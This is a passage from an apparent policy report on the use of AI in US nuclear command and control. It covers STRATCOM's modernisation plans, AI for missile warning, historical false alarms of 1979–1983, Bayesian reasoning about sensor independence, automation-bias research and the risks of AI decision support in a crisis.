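The airborne backups to the command centres on the ground are ageing too. The E-4B is a Boeing 747 from the 1970s with room for the President and a staff, and in 2024 the Air Force chose Sierra Nevada Corporation to build its successor. The E-6B relays orders to submarines, a mission called TACAMO (Take Charge and Move Out), and also serves as Looking Glass, the airborne command post that can launch Minuteman missiles. The E-130J will take over only TACAMO, so in 2025 STRATCOM was studying what should happen to Looking Glass, and the Navy is upgrading the E-6B to keep it flying until fiscal year 2038. Some planners want to spread such work across smaller aircraft, drones and satellites.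 A network with that many relays would need more automatic routing than a few large aircraft do.

Links to conventional forces are multiplying too. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, using AI to merge data and detect threats. The project is conventional, and the Air Force's part of it, the Advanced Battle Management System, has no formal role in nuclear operations. But Hays argues that the new NC3 has to fit with CJADC2, and Pentagon officials have discussed integrating the nuclear and conventional command systems. Such integration is a form of entanglement, and it could bring AI into nuclear decisions even if no one added AI to NC3 itself. For example, if a conventional AI tool flagged unusual movements by Chinese missile launchers, its report could reach officers also watching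 for a nuclear attack.

### STRATCOM's plans

General Cotton, who led STRATCOM until December 2025, argued for using AI in an October 2024 speech. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports that he said sensors produced more data than people could handle and that AI could give leaders more "decision space". He insisted that AI must never make the decisions. He also called for research into the "cascading effects of AI models", into unexpected behaviour, and into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", which might happen through conventional systems.

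Cotton was more practical in his March 2025 statement to Congress. He said that STRATCOM needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification, and that it saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The word "gap" suggests that most of the adoption had yet to happen. That September, Major General Brandon Parker, STRATCOM's director of global operations, said NC3 modernisation would include data analytics, automation, machine learning and AI to help operators (Vergun, 2025, *War Department Continues Nuclear Modernization*).

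Under Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll, the command has begun looking for outside help. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* describes an NC3 Innovation Alliance open to companies, universities and other research bodies outside the federal government. Members join through a cooperative research and development agreement, which normally lets a government laboratory share staff and equipment with partners but not pay them. The invitation is for "innovative technologies" in general. The alliance is therefore a way to find and test ideas, and does not show that STRATCOM has ordered an AI system.

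Outside observers see less urgency. When asked in June 2026 whether nuclear AI was a Pentagon priority, Scharre and Depp (2026) said in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that it was "clearly taking a back seat". In their view, the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to introduce AI at the points in NC3 where people make critical decisions.

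These accounts are compatible, because STRATCOM's officers describe what they want from equipment that will mostly arrive over the next decade, while Scharre and Depp describe where the department's attention is now. But the judgement that nuclear uses of AI are getting less attention than conventional ones is reassuring only about AI deliberately added to nuclear systems. The conventional intelligence and planning tools now getting more attention are the most likely to influence nuclear decisions indirectly.

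### Warning

In nuclear warning, computers already detect and track possible missiles, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes this arrangement as semi-automated. Simple pattern recognition dates back to the infrared satellites of the 1970s, whose software separated the heat of a missile's exhaust from the background.

Machine learning would take over more of the interpretation. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Agahi describes the software's benefits as conditional on its success. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with similar algorithms to distinguish missile trajectories from those of other objects.

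The fullest public description of a more ambitious tool comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on September 24, 2026. The request asks for software that turns live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor readings, maps and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of missile and space threats. The software should distinguish objects that are close together and attribute events to particular actors or types of weapon. Every output should come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the origin of the data.

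Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The system must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute normally and about five gigabytes a minute in bursts. The unit would also favour companies that can test their models on synthetic data, which is useful for threats that no sensor has recorded.

It is uncertain whether this project counts as nuclear AI. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places it in missile defence, where operators must quickly decide when to use scarce interceptors. The request does not mention nuclear command, but Agahi cites the project as an example of AI for nuclear early warning. The confusion is understandable because the military's upgraded early-warning radars serve both nuclear early warning and missile defence. Officers could use the software's results for both, although the request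 does not provide for this.

The difference matters because the request leaves open how much people would have to do. The software must support alerts that an analyst handles, alerts that a person only supervises, and "automated workflows", and it must send results directly to other machines. A false alert might waste an interceptor in missile defence, but in nuclear warning it might reach the President.

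Faster processing would also save less time than the specifications suggest, because no software can remove the ten-minute wait for radar. AI could shorten only the minutes that officers spend interpreting the data, and it would help most if it saved them from debating an ambiguous reading.

Other uses of AI in missile warning are only proposals. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or detect a broken sensor from its odd readings. Hays expects future systems to divide missile tracking among American and allied radars on land and at sea, so that others could take over if an attack disabled one.

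### Planning and conferencing

A planning program would take in the target list, the available weapons, intelligence about the enemy and the President's guidance, and return new strike options or changes to existing ones. Hays thinks such software could help prepare the first response and revise plans after an attack. It could also run very fast wargames to simulate how an enemy might react to each option, and identify choices that people had overlooked.

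STRATCOM cannot produce a large new plan during a crisis, but AI might draft one in minutes. Lawyers would still have to review it, and they might need longer than usual if they could not tell why the program had chosen a particular target. Checking could therefore use up the time saved in drafting, or officers could be tempted to check less.

As far as is publicly known, AI-assisted nuclear planning is still a proposal, but American forces already use AI in conventional planning. In the war with Iran, they used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, and Agahi reports that it greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. An older example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in surveillance images. STRATCOM planners would therefore have working systems to copy if policy allowed it.

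Conferencing has attracted less attention. Here AI would summarise warning assessments and intelligence reports, or decide which information participants should see first. Hays suggests that language software could speed up exchanges between people and machines. He also argues that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences with more advisers. This would be valuable, because more advisers with more time are the main safeguard against an unwise order, but only if officers spend the saved minutes on discussion. A President under attack might decide sooner instead.

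The choice of what to display influences users. Putting one radar track at the top of the screen leads them to worry about that track first. Hays therefore proposes that screens show several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, with their trade-offs, instead of a yes-or-no choice. All of this is still only proposed, and how language models behave when they give such advice is a separate question.

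### Communications and force management

An AI system for communications would monitor the state of every link, including which satellites still work, where an enemy is jamming and how quickly messages arrive. It would then reroute messages or restore damaged connections faster than human operators could. Hays thinks this could be valuable because NC3 has many alternative paths and an attack could close several at once. The new satellites are being developed with such software in mind, but the software is still a proposal.

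Force management means keeping track of what the forces can do. In peacetime, AI could watch the condition of missiles, sensors and links and report anything unusual. After an attack, it could combine satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals to estimate which weapons and command posts had survived. A President who knew that most of the force was intact would have less reason to hurry, so a reliable estimate could help limit a war, though an unreliable one might widen it. The estimate would depend partly on sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The United States carries these sensors mainly on GPS satellites, and Hays finds that their modernisation has fallen behind.

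American policy rules out one use altogether, letting AI decide to launch. Cotton told Congress that people would remain in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing decisions" on beginning or ending nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers at least some of the warning and advice that come before a launch, as well as the launch itself, but it does not bar AI from those earlier steps.

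The role of AI between advice and launch is less settled. Hays mentions that AI might help verify launch orders and spot anomalies when crews prepare to arm weapons. Such checks could make an unauthorised launch less likely. But if the software that controlled arming accepted a forged order or rejected a genuine one, it would weaken one of the two controls it was meant to support.

### Cyber defence and maintenance

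Cyber defence is the only part of NC3 where Scharre and Depp mention ongoing work on AI. Defensive software typically searches records of network activity for signs of an intruder. It can alert a person or act by itself, for instance by disconnecting a suspicious computer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, has been developing programs that defend critical networks autonomously, though not specifically for nuclear forces.

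Congress has good reasons to encourage this work. It requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 could withstand cyberattacks, and human defenders may be too slow for an attack that lasts seconds. In nuclear command, however, a defence that acts by itself could mistake a genuine presidential order for an intrusion and block it, and the weapons might then fail to work when ordered. AI also gives attackers a new target, since they could corrupt the data a program uses to learn what normal activity looks like.

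The Air Force has been unusually open about the least dramatic use of AI, which is maintenance. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026) describes a request for an AI agent to organise information about Minuteman III that is now spread over about 60 unconnected systems, from shared networks to individual hard drives. The agent would draw on design drawings, maintenance records and other sources, and present the results through one interface in near real time. Earlier attempts to bring the data together failed.

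The first phase would cover only restricted unclassified information, and secret material might follow. The Pentagon had already awarded a separate $31 million contract to a company called Air, formerly Govini, whose software examines the missile programme's suppliers. Neither project gives AI any part in launching missiles, and both concern the missiles more than the command system.

The delays to Sentinel explain the interest in the agent. The Government Accountability Office has found that the Air Force could keep Minuteman III in service until 2050, but with considerable risks. By then the oldest missiles would be almost 80. As parts wear out, engineers will need to find old drawings and repair histories more often. If the agent returns the wrong record, they have time to notice, whereas there is rarely time to catch a mistake in missile warning. The main danger may be espionage, because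 a single interface to the whole missile force would be worth more to a spy than any of the 60 systems it draws on.

Hays proposes similar software for NC3 itself. It would use readings from antennas and other equipment to predict which parts were likely to fail, so crews could replace them beforehand.

### Hays's ranking of risks

Hays sorts possible uses into three levels according to how much harm an error could do:

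| Risk | Uses of AI |
|---|---|
| High | Carrying out a nuclear strike without human approval; threat assessments and launch-on-warning decisions based on opaque or unverified models; crisis advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure; detection of false signals that triggers automatic retaliation |
| Medium | Rerouting communications in a way that leaves out key decision-makers; help with choosing targets or allocating forces; automatic routing of messages and orders; selecting the information that leaders see |
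| Low | Monitoring forces, sensors and links; predicting maintenance needs; flagging faults in equipment; training simulators that imitate an enemy |

Most publicly known projects belong at the low end of the table. The Minuteman agent is close to the maintenance tools that Hays considers safest. Nobody has publicly proposed building American forces the automatic strike system at the top of the table. According to Hays, most analysts would likewise limit AI to improving human judgement, strengthening equipment and speeding up work that has no direct part in the use of weapons.

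The ranking is illustrative, and Hays does not attach probabilities to it. It mainly ranks the ways people might use the programs, rather than the programs themselves. A tool that gives crisis advice is high-risk when officers treat its recommendations as authoritative, but the same tool would be low-risk in a training exercise. An accurate description of a system as "decision support" therefore does not show that it is safe, because its safety depends on how much time its users have and how willing they are to disagree with it.

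Fault detection can change category depending on when it is used. Hays places the monitoring of early-warning sensors in the lowest category, which is reasonable on an ordinary day. But Agahi would have operators use it during an alarm to decide whether a warning came from a broken sensor, which would make a maintenance tool part of the threat assessment. If the program missed a fault, officers would have more confidence in a false warning, and if it reported a fault that didn't exist, they might dismiss a real attack.

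Hays mainly advises putting resilience ahead of speed, since faster software may only mean that the President has to decide sooner. On that view, AI that keeps communications working may do more for safety than AI that speeds up warning, although Hays's table lists some rerouting as a medium risk.

### What secrecy leaves unknown

Public evidence is best for the safest uses, partly because of how the Pentagon buys software. The Air Force and the Defense Innovation Unit publish requests when they want commercial companies to compete, and they can easily do so for a project that organises unclassified maintenance records. A classified programme for planning strikes would not appear in such requests. Known projects may therefore cluster at the low end of Hays's table as much because of what the military is willing to advertise as because of what it is doing.

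The rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified, as are the procedures for passing command to an airborne officer if the ground command centres are lost. Outsiders also know little about the electronic locks on modern weapons. Without these details, they cannot work out exactly where a new program would fit or which human checks it would affect.

It is not publicly known whether STRATCOM's planning tools already include machine learning, or whether analysts use language models to prepare intelligence that might reach a nuclear conference. Companies competing for the warning project can demonstrate their products in an unclassified setting, but a winning company must have staff with top-secret clearances, so the later stages could be hidden from the public.

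Scharre and Depp's assessment is the best recent guide to the Pentagon's priorities, and it makes a large hidden programme seem unlikely. It cannot rule out a small one, or an ordinary intelligence tool whose output already reaches the officers who would advise a President.

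## Can AI make a false warning of attack less likely?

Early-warning sensors pick up many things that are not attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists 3,703 routine conferences among American warning officers between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day, and another 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the President.

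There were so many conferences partly because the satellites compared the heat of a possible launch with recordings of earlier Soviet launches, and other events on the ground or in the atmosphere can look similar. Making the system less sensitive would have reduced false alarms but increased the risk of missing an attack. Machine learning is attractive because a classifier that distinguished missiles from other events more accurately could reduce both kinds of error.

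AI could make a false warning less likely only when the error starts in the sensor data. Two of the four serious alarms started there, and the other two started inside NORAD's computers while the sensors were detecting nothing.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on a live display

On November 9, 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet missile attack got into the live warning computers at NORAD, which automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In an explanation for President Carter, passed on by Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown admitted that NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched an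 all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

Officers caught the error by checking data sent directly from the sensors. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some satellite and radar data directly as well as NORAD's analysis. Within a minute they noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and that the radars showed no missiles. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment. No nuclear bombers moved, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President.

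Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later said engineers could not reproduce exactly what had gone wrong. Brown nevertheless assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. In one case a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one, and in the other an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Staff recognised both errors quickly, partly because they knew tests were under way. The military then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

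A classifier might have made the November alarm worse. Its developers would have had to train it largely on simulations, and the alarm came from a simulation of a nuclear attack, so the classifier would probably have recognised the pattern with high confidence. A program that compared NORAD's display with the direct sensor data would have caught the mistake, but that needs only a simple rule that raises a warning if the display shows missiles and the sensors do not.

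### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) uses declassified documents, which disagree on some details, to reconstruct what followed. Two minutes after the first reading, SAC's duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and SAC's display cleared. A few minutes later it showed 2,020 ICBMs. Then a Pentagon display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

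Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different things. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and as a result an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first reading, by which time missiles from Russia would have landed.

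The false numbers returned on June 6, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. Investigators traced the problem to a chip costing less than 50 cents. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had been replacing some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD's staff had been unable to see what their equipment was sending. Podvig points out that the chip's fault does not quite explain every reading, such as a display of six missiles on June 6.

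A classifier for sensor data would not have helped here, because the error arose after the computers had analysed the data. Software that looked for odd outgoing messages might have caught it, but NORAD addressed the problem with ordinary engineering. It added programs to check that each message matched the original data, changed the format of the test messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC also changed its rules. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

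Faster analysis would not have shortened the June 3 alarm much, because officers spent most of the 33 minutes on procedures after they had stopped believing the warning. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous and sees no good reason for the conference.

The official reports also differ on how dangerous the false alarms were. GAO wrote that they "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war. The senators' view fits what happened, because nobody came close to ordering a launch. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, warns that the same fault could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile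 test. A real missile launch during a false alarm would have removed the officers' best reason to doubt the warning.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The best-known Soviet false alarm is harder to document. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that there are almost no written records of Soviet nuclear accidents, so historians depend on memoirs and interviews. The main witness to this alarm was Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of a warning centre near Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983.

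The centre's computers reported an American ICBM launch, then four more. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability "highest". Colleagues who were also watching the American missile forces told him they saw no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computers. He reported a malfunction anyway, although he later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50.

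Petrov doubted the computers partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also told the BBC that the alert looked too good, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure that was possible under the circumstances. His knowledge of American strategy and of his own equipment therefore mattered more than anything in the satellite data.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite saw sunlight. The satellite viewed the missile fields in Montana at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up, and high clouds could then reflect sunlight into the sensor. This reconstruction is unproven, but the Soviet Union seems to have added a satellite with a different view of the missile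 fields the next year, which supports it.

A classifier would have had a better chance here than in the American cases, because the satellite detected real light and the software misclassified it. But the satellite system had entered service only that year, so developers would have had few examples of such reflections to train it on. They would have many more today, since by 2000 Russia already had over 15 years of recordings of natural events that could trigger false detections. The added satellite was still the better remedy, because at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

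Popular accounts probably exaggerate how close the world came to war that night. Podvig's research indicates that Soviet commanders would normally have waited for proof of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering a launch.

### What machine learning could add

A false alarm in 1979 suggests that a good classifier could help by telling falling space debris from missiles. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979) says that on October 3, a radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Objects regularly fall out of orbit, so developers would have plenty of real examples to train a classifier on. Even without a classifier, more computing power might have helped, because GAO found that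 NORAD's computers were too weak to track most of the 4,000 or so objects in space with its most accurate methods.

The other alarm came on March 15, 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands involved four real missile launches. Odom (1980) told the national security adviser in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the range of possible paths for one of the missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected a missile, but where it would land was uncertain. Software that narrowed the range of paths sooner might have made the threat assessment conference unnecessary.

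AI could therefore have helped with these two alarms and possibly with the one in 1983. It would have done little about the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which led to the most military activity and which officials later blamed on a faulty chip and lax testing, according to GAO (1985).

Supporters of AI also want it to find faulty equipment. Agahi argues that software could learn what normal sensor readings look like and tell operators when a warning probably comes from a malfunction. This could help with a sensor that degrades slowly, or with a network that has too many satellites for people to watch. If the software worked within seconds, it might also prevent precautions such as starting bomber engines, which an enemy could notice and misread.

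Faster checks would also give a President more time to deliberate, and even two extra minutes would matter to someone with less than ten to decide. Fewer false alarms could make officers more attentive. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a disturbing complacency about them.

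Even a perfect classifier could provide only limited information. As Agahi notes, detecting a launch is easier than knowing whether it is a threat. That judgement depends on politics and military context. A missile test and an attack may look the same for the first minute.

### How much should an alarm persuade?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much an alarm should change an officer's belief that an attack is under way. It combines three numbers: the probability of an attack as estimated before the alarm (the prior, *p*), the probability that the sensor raises an alarm if there is an attack (*d*), and the probability that it raises one if there is not (*f*).

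Probability of attack after an alarm = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given occasion is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. In a million such occasions there would be about one real attack and 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was real would therefore be only about 0.1 per cent, even though the sensor seems very accurate.

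With a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors were independent of the first's, both would give a false alarm together only about once in a million occasions, roughly as often as a real attack. If both raised an alarm, the chance of attack would be about 50 per cent. This is the statistical case for dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor should confirm a warning.

This argument depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If the second sensor instead gave a false alarm half the times the first did, perhaps because the same software interprets both, there would be about 500 double false alarms for every real attack. An alarm from both sensors would then mean only about a 0.2 per cent chance of attack, so the second alarm would add almost nothing.

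| Evidence | Prior of one in a million | Prior of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from one sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Alarms from two sensors with independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Alarms from two sensors, where the second errs in half the cases in which the first does | 0.2% | 66% |

The right-hand column shows a crisis, when officers might put the prior at one in a thousand. With the same sensors, a single alarm now means about a 50 per cent chance of attack. Officers are right to take a warning more seriously when war is more likely, but if they misjudge how likely war is, they will also misjudge the warning. If the sensors' errors are partly shared, about one in three double alarms would still be false.

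The same arithmetic shows how AI could help or harm. Suppose new software cut each sensor's false-alarm rate to a tenth of its old level. With a one-in-a-million prior and independent errors, a double alarm would then mean about a 99 per cent chance of attack. If the new software caused the sensors to share half their errors, the chance would be about 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the older, independent sensors. False double alarms would also be about 50 times as common as before. Officers used to the older sensors might still treat agreement between the new ones as strong evidence of an attack.

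### Why the real numbers are unknown

Without a real attack to test on, developers cannot measure detection rates. They can measure false alarms in peacetime, but rare errors take a long time to appear. At seven conferences a day, officers would need almost 400 years to see a million cases. Simulations can provide millions of cases in a day, but they include only the errors their designers thought of, and few designers would have thought of a chip that wrote twos in place of zeros.

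The lack of data also makes a classifier's confidence scores hard to interpret. A classifier is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 90 per cent probability happen 90 per cent of the time. One trained on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events could greatly overstate the chance of a real attack. For the single alarm in the example above, it could report 99.9 per cent when the true figure was 0.1 per cent. Developers could correct for this if they knew how likely an attack was, but that is a political judgement that changes from day to day. If they let the classifier raise its scores during a crisis, officers who also allowed for the crisis would count it twice.

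Conditions in a war would also differ from those in the training data. Russia and China are fielding new missiles, and the United States is moving its warning sensors to new orbits. An enemy might jam or damage some sensors, and nuclear explosions could disturb others. Many classifiers will still return a label and a score for data unlike their training data, as the Soviet software apparently did in 1983. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar data, but almost all the data from a nuclear war would be unfamiliar.

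An enemy could also try to fool the software by designing decoys that resemble warheads, tampering with the training data or sending false readings through the network. It might do this to hide an attack or to cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing the system. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater worried about whether crews could handle a real attack if an enemy had first fed erroneous data into the system. Preparing officers for such tricks may also lead them to doubt good evidence that an alarm is false.

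Sharing one model across sensors would combine several of these problems. Satellites and radars rarely make the same mistake, but if one model interprets the data from both, a flaw in it can affect both readings. Two separate models could still share errors if their developers trained them on the same simulations. A mistake could also spread beyond the warning system. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle, in which each system uses the output of the others. Three programs might then appear to confirm an attack when all were relying on one bad reading.

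### When people trust the machine too much

Officers overrode their computers in 1979, 1980 and 1983, which is the best evidence that a human check can work. But Podvig points out that in June 1980 operators gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers, even though they had direct data showing that there was no attack. He suggests imagining an assessment from a sophisticated AI program in place of those numbers. Calling NORAD might not settle the matter if NORAD's own staff did not know how the program had reached its conclusion.

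Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, even though their instruments contradicted it.

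Nuclear forces require two people to prevent unauthorised launches, but a second person may not catch the aid's mistakes. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid had not reported and to follow its bad advice. Two people who look at the same screen can make the same mistake, just like two sensors that share a model.

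Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected their responses.

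These studies are only a rough guide to nuclear warning. The participants were students and members of the public who had little at stake and lacked the training that warning officers receive. Higher stakes might make officers more careful, though officers would also have less time. Horowitz and Kahn's result does suggest that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it led people who had distrusted the software to trust it too much.

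False alarms from automated military systems have led to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Conditions were also unusual, with many friendly aircraft in the sky and few enemy missiles, so a high proportion of the alarms were likely to be false.

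On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as they would expect an attacking fighter to do. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had contributed. Because the crew's reports contradicted the automated system, the incident is not another case of automation bias, though people sometimes cite it as one.

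In terms of the Bayes example, the crew started with a high prior because their ship was already in a battle, and they then misread the evidence to fit it. Better software might have helped by drawing their attention to the aircraft's climb. The case is therefore evidence both for machine assistance and against relying on people to catch every error. A warning officer might trust a wrong assessment from a computer, as the Patriot crews did, or misread a correct one.

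### Training, uncertainty and separate models

Supporters of using AI in warning reply that good training and design can control automation bias. The experiment with two-person crews partly supports this. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but it did not make them better at noticing problems that the computer had failed to report. That is a serious gap for nuclear warning, where a program might dismiss a real attack or fail to report a broken sensor.

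Realistic practice might help more than lectures. Officers could face simulated alarms in which the AI gave a wrong assessment with high confidence, so that disagreeing with it became a normal part of the job. The exercises would have to be kept well away from the live system, because a realistic simulation caused the false alarm of November 1979. Officers would also need permission to act on their doubts. Podvig observes that in June 1980 the checklists had no option for an operator who distrusted the system and could not explain its behaviour.

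Another proposal is to display the program's uncertainty, as the Pentagon's request for missile-warning software requires. This is better than a bare alert, but a badly calibrated score could make matters worse by making a guess look like a measurement. It would be safer for the program to show how much more likely the readings would be in an attack than in a harmless event, and to let people judge how likely an attack was before the readings arrived. That figure would still depend on simulations, so the program should also warn officers when the data look unlike anything in its training set.

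Officers also need to see each sensor's readings separately. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* examines four false alarms and finds that officers decided not to respond in three of them because the satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. Software that merges all the readings into one picture could hide such a disagreement between sensors. In June 1980, officers recognised the false alarm partly because different command posts were seeing different numbers, and a unified display would have shown them all the same wrong number.

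The most promising safeguard is to have different teams train separate models, one on satellite data and one on radar data, with neither model receiving the other's result. NORAD did something similar after the second June alarm, when it switched to a backup computer that the Pentagon said had completely different hardware and software. Full independence is probably impossible, because every team would depend on much the same intelligence about Russian and Chinese missiles. Separate models would also cost more, and they would sometimes disagree, which would take up some of the time AI was supposed to save. But a disagreement would at least give officers a reason to recheck the sensors before they woke the President.

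## How does AI decision support behave in a crisis?

If officers conclude that an attack is real, or if a conventional war is going badly, the President has to decide what to do. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* predicts that AI will play a larger part in supporting such decisions. American policy leaves the choice to a person, but that person may depend on a program for the facts, a forecast of the enemy's response and the list of options.

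### How advice can steer a decision

A language model could condense hundreds of intelligence reports into one page, and the President would not see what it had left out. Suppose Chinese mobile launchers left their bases during a crisis. A summary might mention the movement but omit an analyst's remark that the same units exercise every autumn. Every sentence would be accurate, but the summary would be far more alarming than the full reports. Including too much is also a risk. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify the blind spots in their judgement and speed up escalation, without anyone intending harm.

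Forecasts influence a decision by attaching probabilities to its possible outcomes. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines American forces planning to destroy a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A program might give a 68 per cent chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that it would do nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

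Peters made these figures up to show what such a tool could offer, but they also show how presentation matters. The chance of a nuclear reply is 12 per cent, about one in eight, but a screen that listed the outcomes by likelihood would show it as two small numbers at the bottom. The figures would also depend on what planners had told the program about China's aims and leaders.

Before a program can rank options, someone has to decide what counts as a good result. In another of Peters's examples, the President has ordered a nuclear reply to a Chinese nuclear strike, and a commander asks the program which option would most probably end the war and which carries the greatest risk of an all-out response. The same option could top both lists. If a programmer had already decided how to weigh the chance of ending the war against that risk, the commander would be accepting that judgement without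 seeing it. The commander would find it even harder to notice an option that the program never generated.

An omission in the summary would carry over into the forecast and the ranking, just as one bad reading affects every warning program that shares it. Automation bias would make people less likely to notice the omission.

### The first experiments

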